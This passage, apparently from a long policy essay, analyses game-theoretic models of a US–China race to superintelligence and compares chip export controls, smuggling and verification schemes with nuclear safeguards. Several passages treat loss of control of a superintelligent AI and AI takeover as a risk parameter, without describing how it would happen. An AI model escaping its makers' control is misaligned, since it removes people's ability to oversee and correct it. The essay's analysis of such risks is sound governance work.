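Rendall and colleagues think such a race would be dangerous in three ways, two of them familiar from earlier arms races. The most obvious is that the United States could lose. At most one country can come first, so an American who starts a race because coming second would be terrible makes that outcome more likely, unless China was going to race anyway.

A race could also lead to war. It would speed up the use of AI in weapons and leave people less time to decide in a crisis. Some governments might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. AI capabilities are harder to count or measure than missiles and aircraft, so two governments could each believe they were stronger and would win. They might also fear that superintelligence would help the other side find their submarines or shoot down all their missiles, which would make nuclear retaliation impossible. The political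 scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such efforts, but a government that feared losing its ability to retaliate might still be quicker to attack.

Rendall and colleagues see several reasons to doubt that anyone would attack a rival's AI programme to stop it. Policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not work, and it is hard to imagine a government bombing a nuclear power's data centres over something that looks harmless. But they add that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a visible surge in a rival's AI might frighten a government into doing so again. Disbelief in superintelligence makes a preventive war less likely, but it also makes governments less careful about the AI itself.

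The new danger, according to Rendall and colleagues, is that people would lose control of the AI. A race would leave less time to work out how to make superintelligence do what its makers intend, and money and staff would go toward speed. Secrecy would make public debate harder, and the two countries would struggle to cooperate on safety. Rendall and colleagues also expect racers to relax their precautions, based partly on a short mathematical model from 2013.

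### How a race makes people cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

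A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Another parameter, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. If µ is 0.5, the most skilled team is only half a point ahead of the least skilled in the race, while any team can gain a full point by going from complete safety to none.

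Suppose everyone knows every team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the next team by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can let it win and expect a payoff of s(1 − e), the chance that the leader's AI works times the value of a rival's success. Or the follower can win by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. The follower does better by cutting if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The highest safety level at which the leader still wins is therefore Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

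For example, a leader with a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 1 chooses a safety level of 0.2 and has an 80 per cent chance of causing a disaster. With the same gap and an enmity of 0.2, the leader can be completely safe.

Armstrong and colleagues also consider n teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the team gains εse/µ. It also loses ε/n, because it is more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ/(en).

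With e = 1 and µ = 0.5, this gives a safety level of 0.25 for two teams and 0.1 for five. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its gap, which averages µ/(n + 1), or about 0.17 for two teams and 0.08 for five. The chance of a disaster is therefore:

| Number of teams | Capabilities unknown | Capabilities public |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 75% | 83% |
| Five | 90% | 92% |

(If each team knows only its own capability, the risks at these settings are the same as when capabilities are public.)

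Nobody knows the real value of µ or e, so these percentages are not forecasts, but they do show that less hostile teams would be much safer. If enmity falls from 1 to 0.5, the risk with two teams drops from 75 to 50 per cent when capabilities are unknown, and from 83 to 67 per cent when they are public. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

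The more surprising result in "Racing to the Precipice" is that a race becomes more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities, because a leader who learns that a rival is close behind will drop its precautions. This depends heavily on the assumption that the leading team always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck to the model, so that a weaker team sometimes wins. They found that knowing each other's capabilities is then more dangerous than each team knowing only its own, but only if small leads still usually decide the race. Otherwise the shared knowledge tends to reduce the danger, because teams often discover that they are far apart and compete less.

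Both models also assume that every rival is racing, so they leave out knowledge that could stop a race. Einstein said in 1947 that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known that the Germans would fail.

The model of Armstrong and colleagues has a larger gap for anyone who wants a careful developer to get there first. All its teams have the same preferences and differ only in capability, so none is more careful by nature, and the model cannot test whether it matters who leads. Its derivation does contain a warning, however, because the limit of Δ/e comes from the follower's calculation and does not depend on the leader's conscience. A more careful leader with the same rival would presumably face the same limit, and could exceed it only by accepting defeat.

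### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

People who think that a race is inevitable usually describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* illustrates this with two countries that could build nuclear weapons. Building them costs 1, and a country that has them alone can take 2 from the other. If neither builds, both get 0. If only one builds, it gets 1 and the other gets −2. If both build, neither can take anything from the other, and each gets −1. Each country does better by building whatever the other does, so both build and end up at −1.

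In a trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained, and racing if the other races. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is of this kind, and they use the racers' own assumptions to show it. Someone who wants to race believes that superintelligence would let its owner defeat a nuclear power. In that case a rival has every reason to attack the project before it is finished, a system that escaped control could defeat its own makers, and the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own democracy. A country that took these dangers seriously would rather that nobody built the thing. These are the payoffs they suggest to a state that has to choose:

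| | Other state holds back | Other state races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

(They print the unequal pairs in an order that, by the usual convention, would make holding back better in every case. Their text makes it clear that they mean a trust dilemma.)

Holding back is better by 8 if the other state holds back, and racing is better by 1 if the other state races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and the outcome depends on what each state expects of the other. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival doing the same is greater than one in nine. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification of an agreement could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

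But that conclusion depends on the table's value of zero for holding back alone. If a government thinks that holding back alone would mean permanent subjection, and values it at −50, the game is still a trust dilemma, but the government now needs to be about 86 per cent sure that its rival will also hold back. Advocates of racing often judge a Chinese victory this way, so they can accept that the game is a trust dilemma and still want to race.

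Katzke and Futerman reach the same conclusion with their own example. In it, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America does not. If American leaders consider a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, they will build their own. An agreement would change their minds only if it cut the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 per cent.

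Inspectors might manage that if they could tell a superintelligence project from ordinary AI work. Katzke and Futerman expect that inspectors could, because such a project would need the very largest data centres and would not yet be part of the economy. This seems optimistic, because the most capable models are also commercial products, and the developer of a dangerous system might begin by training what looked like the next version of a popular model.

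In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the prisoner's dilemma turns into a trust dilemma once a loss of control is likely enough. How likely it has to be depends on how bad the catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning. If it would be nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the probability of an AI takeover at 10 per cent or more, so by their own estimates an agreement with China could be stable. In this model, how bad it would be to lose the race doesn't affect the threshold. It does affect how much trust the players need, as the change from 0 to −50 shows, and building that trust may be the harder problem in practice.

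In Abraham and colleagues' model, the game can be either kind, depending on the parameter values. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that builds AGI first gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the slower country has a probability x, less than one half, of coming first. Otherwise, their chances are equal. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger.

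If a country accelerates while its rival stays at the baseline pace, it loses c but gains (0.5 − x)(A − B), because it is more likely to get the larger prize. If the gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the structure of a trust dilemma. For example, if A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain is 2, so c = 1 produces a prisoner's dilemma and c = 3 produces a coordination game.

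The pessimists have a point, because governments may not believe that the cost, c, is large. In the model, each country bears the full cost even if only one of them accelerates, so a country whose rival is accelerating faces the danger anyway and always does better by accelerating too. This assumption about the cost is a little harsh, since a careful country that came first might avoid the disaster.

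Abraham and colleagues also examine a longer game in which AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and both countries earn something from ordinary AI while they wait. If steady development earns more than rushing, restraint is easier to sustain, especially when AGI seems far off. But rushing may earn more when customers choose the newest model. A country that accelerates alone then earns extra money in every round, so a longer wait makes restraint harder. Commercial competition could therefore keep two countries racing even if both fear the outcome.

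The threat of retaliation could help countries cooperate. Each might promise to keep to the baseline pace until the other breaks the agreement, and then to accelerate permanently. This works if AGI is distant enough and each country is better off when both develop steadily than when both accelerate. But the countries have to be able to detect cheating, so Abraham and colleagues insist on ways to share information and verify commitments. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), finds that adding cumulative risks to a model of the race could likewise create conditions for cooperation.

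### When a leader would pause

In most of these games the countries are equally strong, but Roussel and colleagues allow one to be ahead. They also allow losing control of AI to be much worse than losing the race to the bitterest enemy, whereas Armstrong and colleagues treat the two as equally bad when enmity is at its highest. The Roussel paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence until there is wide agreement that it is safe. Another paper by one of the seven, Leonard Dung, is the one on the three dangers.

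Each country either pauses, with safety s = 1, or races, with a lower s. Winning safely is worth 1. Losing to a rival whose AI is safe is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and a loss of control costs both countries C. If the rival's safety is r, a country's expected payoff is:

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

The chance of winning depends on the capability gap Δ and the contest's unpredictability σ. If both countries make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)). If one country races while its rival pauses, its odds of winning are multiplied by exp(b), where b = (1 − s)/σ.

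A country should pause if C is above a certain threshold, which depends on what its rival does. If L is its chance of losing when both make the same choice, the thresholds are:

- If the rival pauses: C = W/(1 − s) × (1 − exp(−b)) × L − 1
- If the rival races: C = sW/(1 − s) × (exp(b) − 1) × L − 1

Roussel and colleagues set s at 0.85 for a country that races, so that its victory brings a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. They base this on surveys of AI researchers and admit that the surveys are very uncertain. Take W = 1, so that the loser gets nothing, and σ = 0.1. The boost is then 1.5, and simple arithmetic with their formulas gives these thresholds:

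| | Pause against a pausing rival if C is above | Pause against a racing rival if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Either country, at parity | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Leader, with a gap of 0.2 | −0.4 (so always) | 1.4 |
| Follower, with a gap of 0.2 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

If a loss of control is twice as bad as winning is good (C = 2), countries at parity are in a trust dilemma, because C lies between the two thresholds. Each gets 0.50 if both pause and 0.13 if both race. A country that races alone gets 0.45, and one that pauses alone gets −0.06. Pausing together is best for both, but only slightly better than racing against a country that has paused. Each would therefore need to be about 79 per cent sure that the other will pause for pausing to be worthwhile. That is a lot of trust for two rivals, and far more than the one in nine that follows from Katzke and Futerman's payoffs.

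With a gap of 0.2, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, because C = 2 is above both of the leader's thresholds. The follower races whatever the leader does, because C is below both of the follower's thresholds. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "subversion". Racing while the leader pauses gives the follower a 38 per cent chance of winning, compared with 12 per cent if both paused. The overall risk of catastrophe is about 6 per cent, compared with 15 per cent if both race.

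The two countries have the same preferences here, as the teams do in the 2013 model. The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the follower races because it probably won't. If they swapped positions, they would swap policies too. This supports part of the case for getting there first, since a comfortable lead makes caution easier, but any country with the lead would have the same reason to be cautious. A leader who pauses also gives up some of the lead that made pausing attractive.

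Roussel and colleagues present their result as showing that a moratorium can be in a country's own interest, but in their formulas somebody always wins the race, even when both countries pause. If both pause at parity, each still has an even chance of getting a completely safe superintelligence, which is why pausing together is worth 0.50. A real moratorium would give neither country a superintelligence, at least for some time. The model therefore compares reckless development with perfectly careful development, and it assumes that any country that slows down can be perfectly careful.

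Doubling σ to 0.2 also lowers the thresholds at parity from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2, because recklessness then gives less of an advantage. Since somebody always wins, σ is closer to the amount of luck in the contest, though Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all.

They hope for a moratorium because they think the value governments assign to C is rising. In 2023, more than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Later that year, 28 countries signed a declaration at Bletchley Park, in England, that raised concerns about catastrophic risks from AI, and several governments then set up AI safety institutes. In a more recent poll, 64 per cent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

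This shows that concern has spread, but the opinion polls are American and most of the official steps date from 2023 and 2024. The number that matters in the model is the one American and Chinese leaders believe. In September 2026 President Trump was still saying that America was ahead of China and would stay there. Roussel and colleagues themselves point out that a governing party in the United States may choose a policy that is bad for the country in the long run because it has to think about the next presidential election.

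## Computing power compared with fissile material

An agreement to slow down AI would need a way to check that both sides were complying. Nuclear inspectors check compliance mostly by tracking fissile material, and many proposals for AI involve tracking chips instead. Whether that could work depends on how many of the properties that make fissile material possible to track are shared by chips.

Fissile material is well suited to inspection because every nuclear bomb needs it and it is scarce, hard to make and easy to detect. Physics also sets the amount a bomb needs, which has changed little since 1945. People seldom mention this last property, but chips differ most from fissile material in this respect.

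### How inspectors account for bomb material

A state with a full safeguards agreement declares its nuclear material to the IAEA and explains how each of its plants works. The agency divides a plant into areas and picks the points where the operator has to measure whatever enters or leaves. The operator keeps a running account. About once a year the plant takes stock, and inspectors compare the books with the state's reports and measure some of the material themselves. They then calculate:

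material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 35 kg, it should end with 105 kg. If there are only 103 kg, the missing 2 kg may not have been stolen, since every measurement is slightly wrong and some material sticks to the pipes. The inspectors have to judge whether the gap is too big for these causes to explain.

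They also have to know how big a loss would matter. The IAEA uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235). Below 20 per cent, the figure rises to 75 kg of uranium-235, because the material needs more enrichment before it can be used in a bomb.

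How often inspectors visit depends on how quickly a state could turn diverted material into bomb components. The agency assumes that the state has already built its workshops and tested the other parts of the bomb. On that assumption, the conversion would take 7 to 10 days from plutonium metal, one to three months from spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months from low-enriched uranium.

These numbers are less scientific than they look. Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the agency's 8 kg. If the agency adopted 4 kg, it would have to inspect about twice as often, when it is already short of money. Moore thinks this makes any change politically difficult, and that the system arguably has a gap if 8 kg is too high.

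Accounting is also not enough at large plants. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within one per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The agency therefore adds seals and cameras. Its list of tricks to look out for includes falsifying records, borrowing material from another plant during inspections, and replacing stolen fuel with dummies.

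For a long time inspectors concentrated on what states had declared. Then they discovered undeclared material and plants in some states with full agreements, and in the 1990s the agency began to look at each country as a whole. In countries with full agreements, it now tries to detect diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared plants, and anything else the state never declared.

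### How chips compare

Advanced chips are, if anything, harder to make than fissile material. Pakistan and North Korea have both produced fissile material, but neither could produce anything like an Nvidia chip. Nvidia dominates the design of advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production. TSMC relies on machines from ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of the most advanced equipment for printing circuits. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes mainly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The United States brought that memory under its export controls in December 2024, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

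Large collections of chips are also hard to hide. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that the world had more than 15 million "H100 equivalents" in January 2026. Analysts use the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, as a unit of computing power. Together the chips needed over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice as much as New York City. At roughly 0.7 kilowatts each, 145,000 H100 equivalents would draw about 100 megawatts, which would require power lines that people would notice. Infrared images can also reveal the chips' heat.

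Unlike fissile material, a stored chip gives off no radiation and leaves no telltale particles in the warehouse. A power meter can show that a data centre is busy, but the computer scientist Samar Ansari notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. Ansari adds that nobody has published a false-alarm rate for this kind of monitoring.

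Most work done with computing power is harmless, whereas highly enriched uranium has so few civilian uses that a state that wants some has to explain why. Nvidia's chips were developed from video game components, and a customer who orders ten thousand may want to run a chatbot or design drugs. An inspectorate that treated every large purchase as suspicious would spend nearly all its time on innocent customers.

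Inspectors can count chips, an advantage over plutonium that the comparison tends to hide. Nobody can divert a small fraction of each chip and attribute the loss to imprecise measurement, so a register of chips would have no equivalent of the 80 kg of plutonium lost in measurement error. The H100 also has cryptographic keys fused into it at the factory, which could serve as a serial number much harder to fake than a sticker.

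A chip can switch from a permitted job to a forbidden one without being moved, so an inspector's count of chips would still be correct. The nearest nuclear case is an operator who secretly puts uranium into a declared reactor to make plutonium, which the IAEA treats as misuse of the plant. AI inspectors would face that problem at every data centre. They would need to know where the chips were and what they were doing, possibly for a user in another country.

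### Export controls on chips

American export controls are the nearest thing to a non-proliferation regime for chips. They began in October 2022 with a ban on selling the most advanced chips to China. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* describes several changes of direction since then. In 2023 the government tightened the limits because Nvidia had designed chips that fell just below them. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the licence requirement to the whole world, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the extension. Late in 2025, President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to China.

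Between December 2025 and May 2026, the US government approved the shipment of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies. Not all of them may be delivered. The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026) reports that Beijing has been reluctant to buy H200s while its own chip industry gains momentum. The newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remain off limits.

Until November 2026 a Chinese company could also rent the chips it was not allowed to buy. An investor quoted in the same article said that a chip could sit in Malaysia "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because nothing was shipped to the user. Chinese technology companies lease about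 65 per cent of data-centre capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). The nuclear regime never had to deal with remote access, because plutonium cannot be used over the internet.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close the gap. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) sets out the details. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in China and certain other countries. The limit is about 750 H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Linked data centres count as one. If a data centre's operator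 won't identify its customers, the government presumes that the exporter knew. Systems that only recommend products or videos are exempt.

The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with some exceptions. It abolishes the unenforced Biden rule, which included a control on the export of model weights. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed abroad can need new permission if their owner changes how they are used. This brings the controls closer to nuclear safeguards, since they now cover what people do with a chip after the sale. However, the IAEA can send inspectors, while the new rule relies on companies to question their customers.

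### How many chips get through

Estimates of chip smuggling vary widely. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates that 140,000 AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026). Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* (2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that a total of 660,000 H100 equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million, excluding rented chips.

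The research firm SemiAnalysis has gone higher still. It thinks that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China, which Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts to between 1.5 and 2.1 million chips, depending on the type. (Another figure attributed to Epoch, about two million chips in 2024 and 2025, is also in circulation, and it's not clear how it fits with the 660,000.)

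Documented cases of chip smuggling add up to much less than the estimates, and most of the difference is inferred from what investigators haven't found. C4ADS, an American non-profit that works from public records, traced shipments worth $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports this figure along with Epoch's view that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's AI computing power, and possibly most of it.

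China's total is uncertain too. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counted chips by source, while a colleague worked backwards from what Chinese models would need. Both estimates were roughly 2.8 million H100 equivalents. The agreement is encouraging, but the analysts claim to be right only within a factor of ten. The IAEA worries about losing track of 8 kg of plutonium, whereas the best outside analysts can't say whether China has one million chips or several million.

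In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro, a Californian server maker, in a smuggling case. A Bangkok firm had bought about $2.5 billion of servers, supposedly for use in Thailand, and prosecutors allege that at least $510 million of them went on to China. The accused allegedly used a hair dryer to remove labels from real servers, then stuck them on dummies for inspectors to find. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes a similar trick, the use of dummy nuclear fuel.

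GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* reports that the checks often fell to local salespeople at Nvidia and Super Micro, who had an interest in selling more servers. There was also an obvious warning sign, because officials say in Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* that the Bangkok firm lacked the roughly 100 megawatts of data-centre space its purchases would have needed. Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country is an opportunity and no "red flag".

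So the leaks are evidence partly of how hard chips are to control and partly of how badly controls work with hardly any inspectors. Nuclear safeguards would leak too if the company that sold the uranium did the checking. The American controls also try to deny chips to China, a rival that has not agreed to them, as Groves tried to deny ore to rivals, whereas a treaty would at least start from consent.

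### A threshold that moves

Even with a perfect count of chips, someone would still have to decide how many are too many. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, for example, is fifty times the level at which the European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risks. A chip such as the H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice, so the run would take 1.25 × 10¹² chip-seconds. Finishing it in 100 days (8.64 million seconds) would require about 145,000 chips.

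That number could serve as the significant quantity of compute, except that it keeps falling. Researchers find better ways to train, so the same capability needs fewer operations each year. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, or six times, the same model needs:

| Years from now | Chips, at three times a year | Chips, at six times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 145,000 | 145,000 |
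| 1 | 48,000 | 24,000 |
| 2 | 16,000 | 4,000 |
| 3 | 5,400 | 670 |

The power falls as well, from about 100 megawatts to 11 after two years at the slower rate, or to less than 3 at the faster one. A large hospital might use that much. (Better chips would reduce the numbers further.)

Published estimates of how fast compute requirements fall vary. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that the compute needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition had halved every 16 months, a factor of 1.7 a year. For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that it had halved about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen, which is a factor of 2.8 a year with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. A factor of three a year is therefore close to the middle of the language-model estimate, and a factor of six is a little above its upper end. Both studies measured the compute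 needed to match an old test score, which may not be a good guide to the compute needed to match a dangerous ability.

Uranium enrichment also became more efficient, which made it much easier to hide. The first large American plants pushed uranium gas through porous barriers, in buildings that covered dozens of acres. Centrifuges need about one fiftieth of the electricity for the same work, and a centrifuge plant can fit inside a mountain, as Iran's does at Fordow. The non-proliferation regime had to adapt by tightening controls on equipment and searching for undeclared plants.

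But the switch to centrifuges took decades and happened once. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, they would match the savings from centrifuges in about three and a half years and then keep improving. Centrifuges also did not change the significant quantity. A bomb-maker with the best centrifuges still needs 25 kg of uranium-235, so inspectors knew how much material to look for. Nobody has found a comparable minimum amount of computing power for AI.

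The new American limit of 750 chips shows how better training methods can weaken a rule. With today's methods, 750 chips would need about 53 years for the training run above. If training efficiency triples each year, they could do it in 100 days after less than five years of progress, or after about three years if it grows sixfold each year. A customer who rented 750 chips from each of several unconnected data centres would reach that point sooner, if training over ordinary internet connections keeps improving. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers on different continents.

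*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that an expert panel revise the threshold regularly. The panel would give models a broad set of tests and lower the threshold whenever a model reached the same level with less compute. This would help, but the panel could only react after somebody had made an improvement and disclosed it, and companies have good reasons to keep such improvements secret.

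Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on the rule's purpose. The compute used in the largest training runs has doubled about every six months, and Ansari cites a proposal to raise the European threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations. Raising it makes sense if the rule is meant to cover the leading models of the day, but if the rule is meant to stop a particular ability from spreading, the threshold has to fall. Export controls that aim to preserve an American lead are the first kind of rule and non-proliferation is the second, so success at one is little evidence of success at the other.

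A developer can also stay under a training limit and gain capability in other ways. It can train somebody else's model a bit more, teach a small model to imitate a large one, enlarge a model after training, or let a finished model run longer on each answer. The last method moves compute from training to use, which the limit does not cover.

### Whether AI has anything to withhold

Horowitz and Kahn conclude from problems like these that AI has no equivalent to plutonium or enriched uranium. They write in AI Frontiers that the nuclear regime is essentially an export cartel, and that a cartel only works if its members control something nobody else can get without them, which economists call excludable. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition.

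Critics of the analogy accept that computing power is the closest equivalent to fissile material, and that a handful of firms control its supply. But they think this concentration is temporary, because China already has strong reasons to build its own chip industry and controls add to them. Smuggling shows that chips get through even tight controls. Better algorithms reduce the need for chips, and using ever more computing power may stop producing large gains. If free models that trail the best ones are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, states will have less reason to acquire restricted chips.

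On the present state of affairs the evidence is against them. Of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025, only two used Chinese chips for training, according to Expansión. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, examined the weights of leading Chinese open-weight models more recently and found signs of training on Blackwell chips, as reported by Fernholz, in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*. Critics of the controls can cite this as proof that they leak. It also suggests that Chinese developers couldn't easily do without the chips, because people don't pay smugglers for something they can get at home. (Some of the training may have happened legally, in data centres abroad.)

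Their argument about time is much better. Huawei says its next AI chip will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, although training on Chinese chips still takes more time and engineering. Ansari, who is far more hopeful about compute, also thinks the period in which a few manufacturers can make controls work is ending. The table of falling chip numbers shows that a state that could never match the American total might still reach a fixed level of danger.

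Whether an input is excludable, meaning that others can be kept from getting it, may be a matter of degree. Nine states have nuclear weapons, so fissile material was never perfectly excludable. Georgia Adamson of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, calculates that with no exports and no smuggling in 2026, the United States would get 31 times as much AI computing power as China. That would be a huge advantage at the frontier, where developers use all the chips they can get, but it would do little to stop China from training a model like last year's. Computing power is therefore excludable mainly at the frontier, and hardly at all for a developer content to be two or three years behind.

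### What inspectors could verify

Horowitz and Kahn mostly discuss denial. A treaty would work differently because its members would accept inspection. Mauricio Baker, who studied the history of nuclear arms control, concluded in 2023 that with enough preparation, the problems of verifying an AI treaty could become no harder than those nuclear inspectors had handled before. That preparation would include finding ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and starting an incomplete system early so that governments could fill its gaps quickly once they wanted to.

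Two years later Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, worked out what such a system might contain. They considered only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared training runs were what the developer claimed, that known data centres were running no other large jobs, and that nobody had a hidden data centre. These goals are close to the IAEA's three, but apply to computation instead of nuclear material.

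They propose six layers of checks, each of which could in principle verify compliance alone:

- Security features inside the chips would keep a record of what they had done.
- Devices on the cables would intercept the data that passes between chips and compare it with the declared work.
- Sensors would measure things like power use, and inspectors would check whether the declared work added up to the total.
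- Whistleblower programmes would protect and reward staff who reported violations.
- Inspectors would interview staff and look for inconsistencies.
- Intelligence agencies would carry on spying.

There are six so that a cheat would need to defeat all of them. States could start on the last three fairly soon, since they require no new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that chose loyal staff and trained them to lie. The other three are better suited to catching such a government. Baker and colleagues expect that people could get around these three until there is substantial progress on a long list of research problems, though they found a plausible solution to each.

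Ansari went through 20 methods in April 2026 and sorted them by how close they are to working. A selection looks like this:

| State of development | Methods |
|---|---|
| Works now | Cloud companies' billing records, rough power monitoring, customs data, visits to data centres, export controls |
| Needs engineering | Identity checks across cloud companies, a register of chips, location checks by signal delay |
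| Needs research | Operation counters on chips, proof of training, remote off-switches |
| Only an idea | Training runs that need several governments' approval, chips that can't join large clusters |

Some current monitoring methods work only when the operator cooperates. Software can recognise AI training from a data centre's power use and network traffic with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. Billing records help when the customer rents from a cloud company, but not when a state owns the data centre.

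Location checks are probably the most promising of the methods that need only engineering. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that replies within two thousandths can't be more than 300 km away. With a server in Singapore, a chip in Shanghai could not pass for one in Johor, because the round trip would take at least 25 thousandths. A network of several dozen servers might cost less than $1 million over several years. Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built a tool of this kind, and a year later it said that some AI data centres outside the United States would have to use one, but it has opposed a bill that would make location checks compulsory.

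Proof of training is further off. The developer would save copies of the model's weights at intervals and list the data used between them. An inspector could then pick an interval at random, repeat that part of the training and check whether it produced the same weights. The protocols are still immature, and the inspector would need a computer that both sides trusted. The security features of current chips might help, but they don't yet work across the thousands of chips in a large training run.

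A treaty would depend most on these unfinished methods, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes. Ansari sensibly sets a lower standard. Seals on nuclear material don't stop anyone from breaking in, but they let inspectors see that somebody did. Governance hardware could reveal tampering in the same way and leave the response to governments, which is easier than building a chip that no state can tamper with.

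Secrecy may be a harder problem than tampering. In 1946, inspections that could have reassured the Americans would also have shown them where to bomb. Similarly, a network tap that reads the traffic between chips might let a rival copy the model. Baker and colleagues want devices that both sides have examined and that report only whether the rules were followed. If these could be made to work, the United States might even sell more chips to China, on condition that it could see how they were used.

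Counters on chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, according to one estimate that Ansari cites, and another four years to spread widely enough, for a total of five and a half to eight years. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, which is not certain, a training run that now needs 145,000 chips would need about 340 after five and a half years and 22 after eight. Both numbers are far below the thousands of chips that the six layers are meant to monitor. Whistleblowers can report a project however few chips it uses, but a project that fits in one room has fewer people who might report it.

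## Model weights and know-how compared with fissile material

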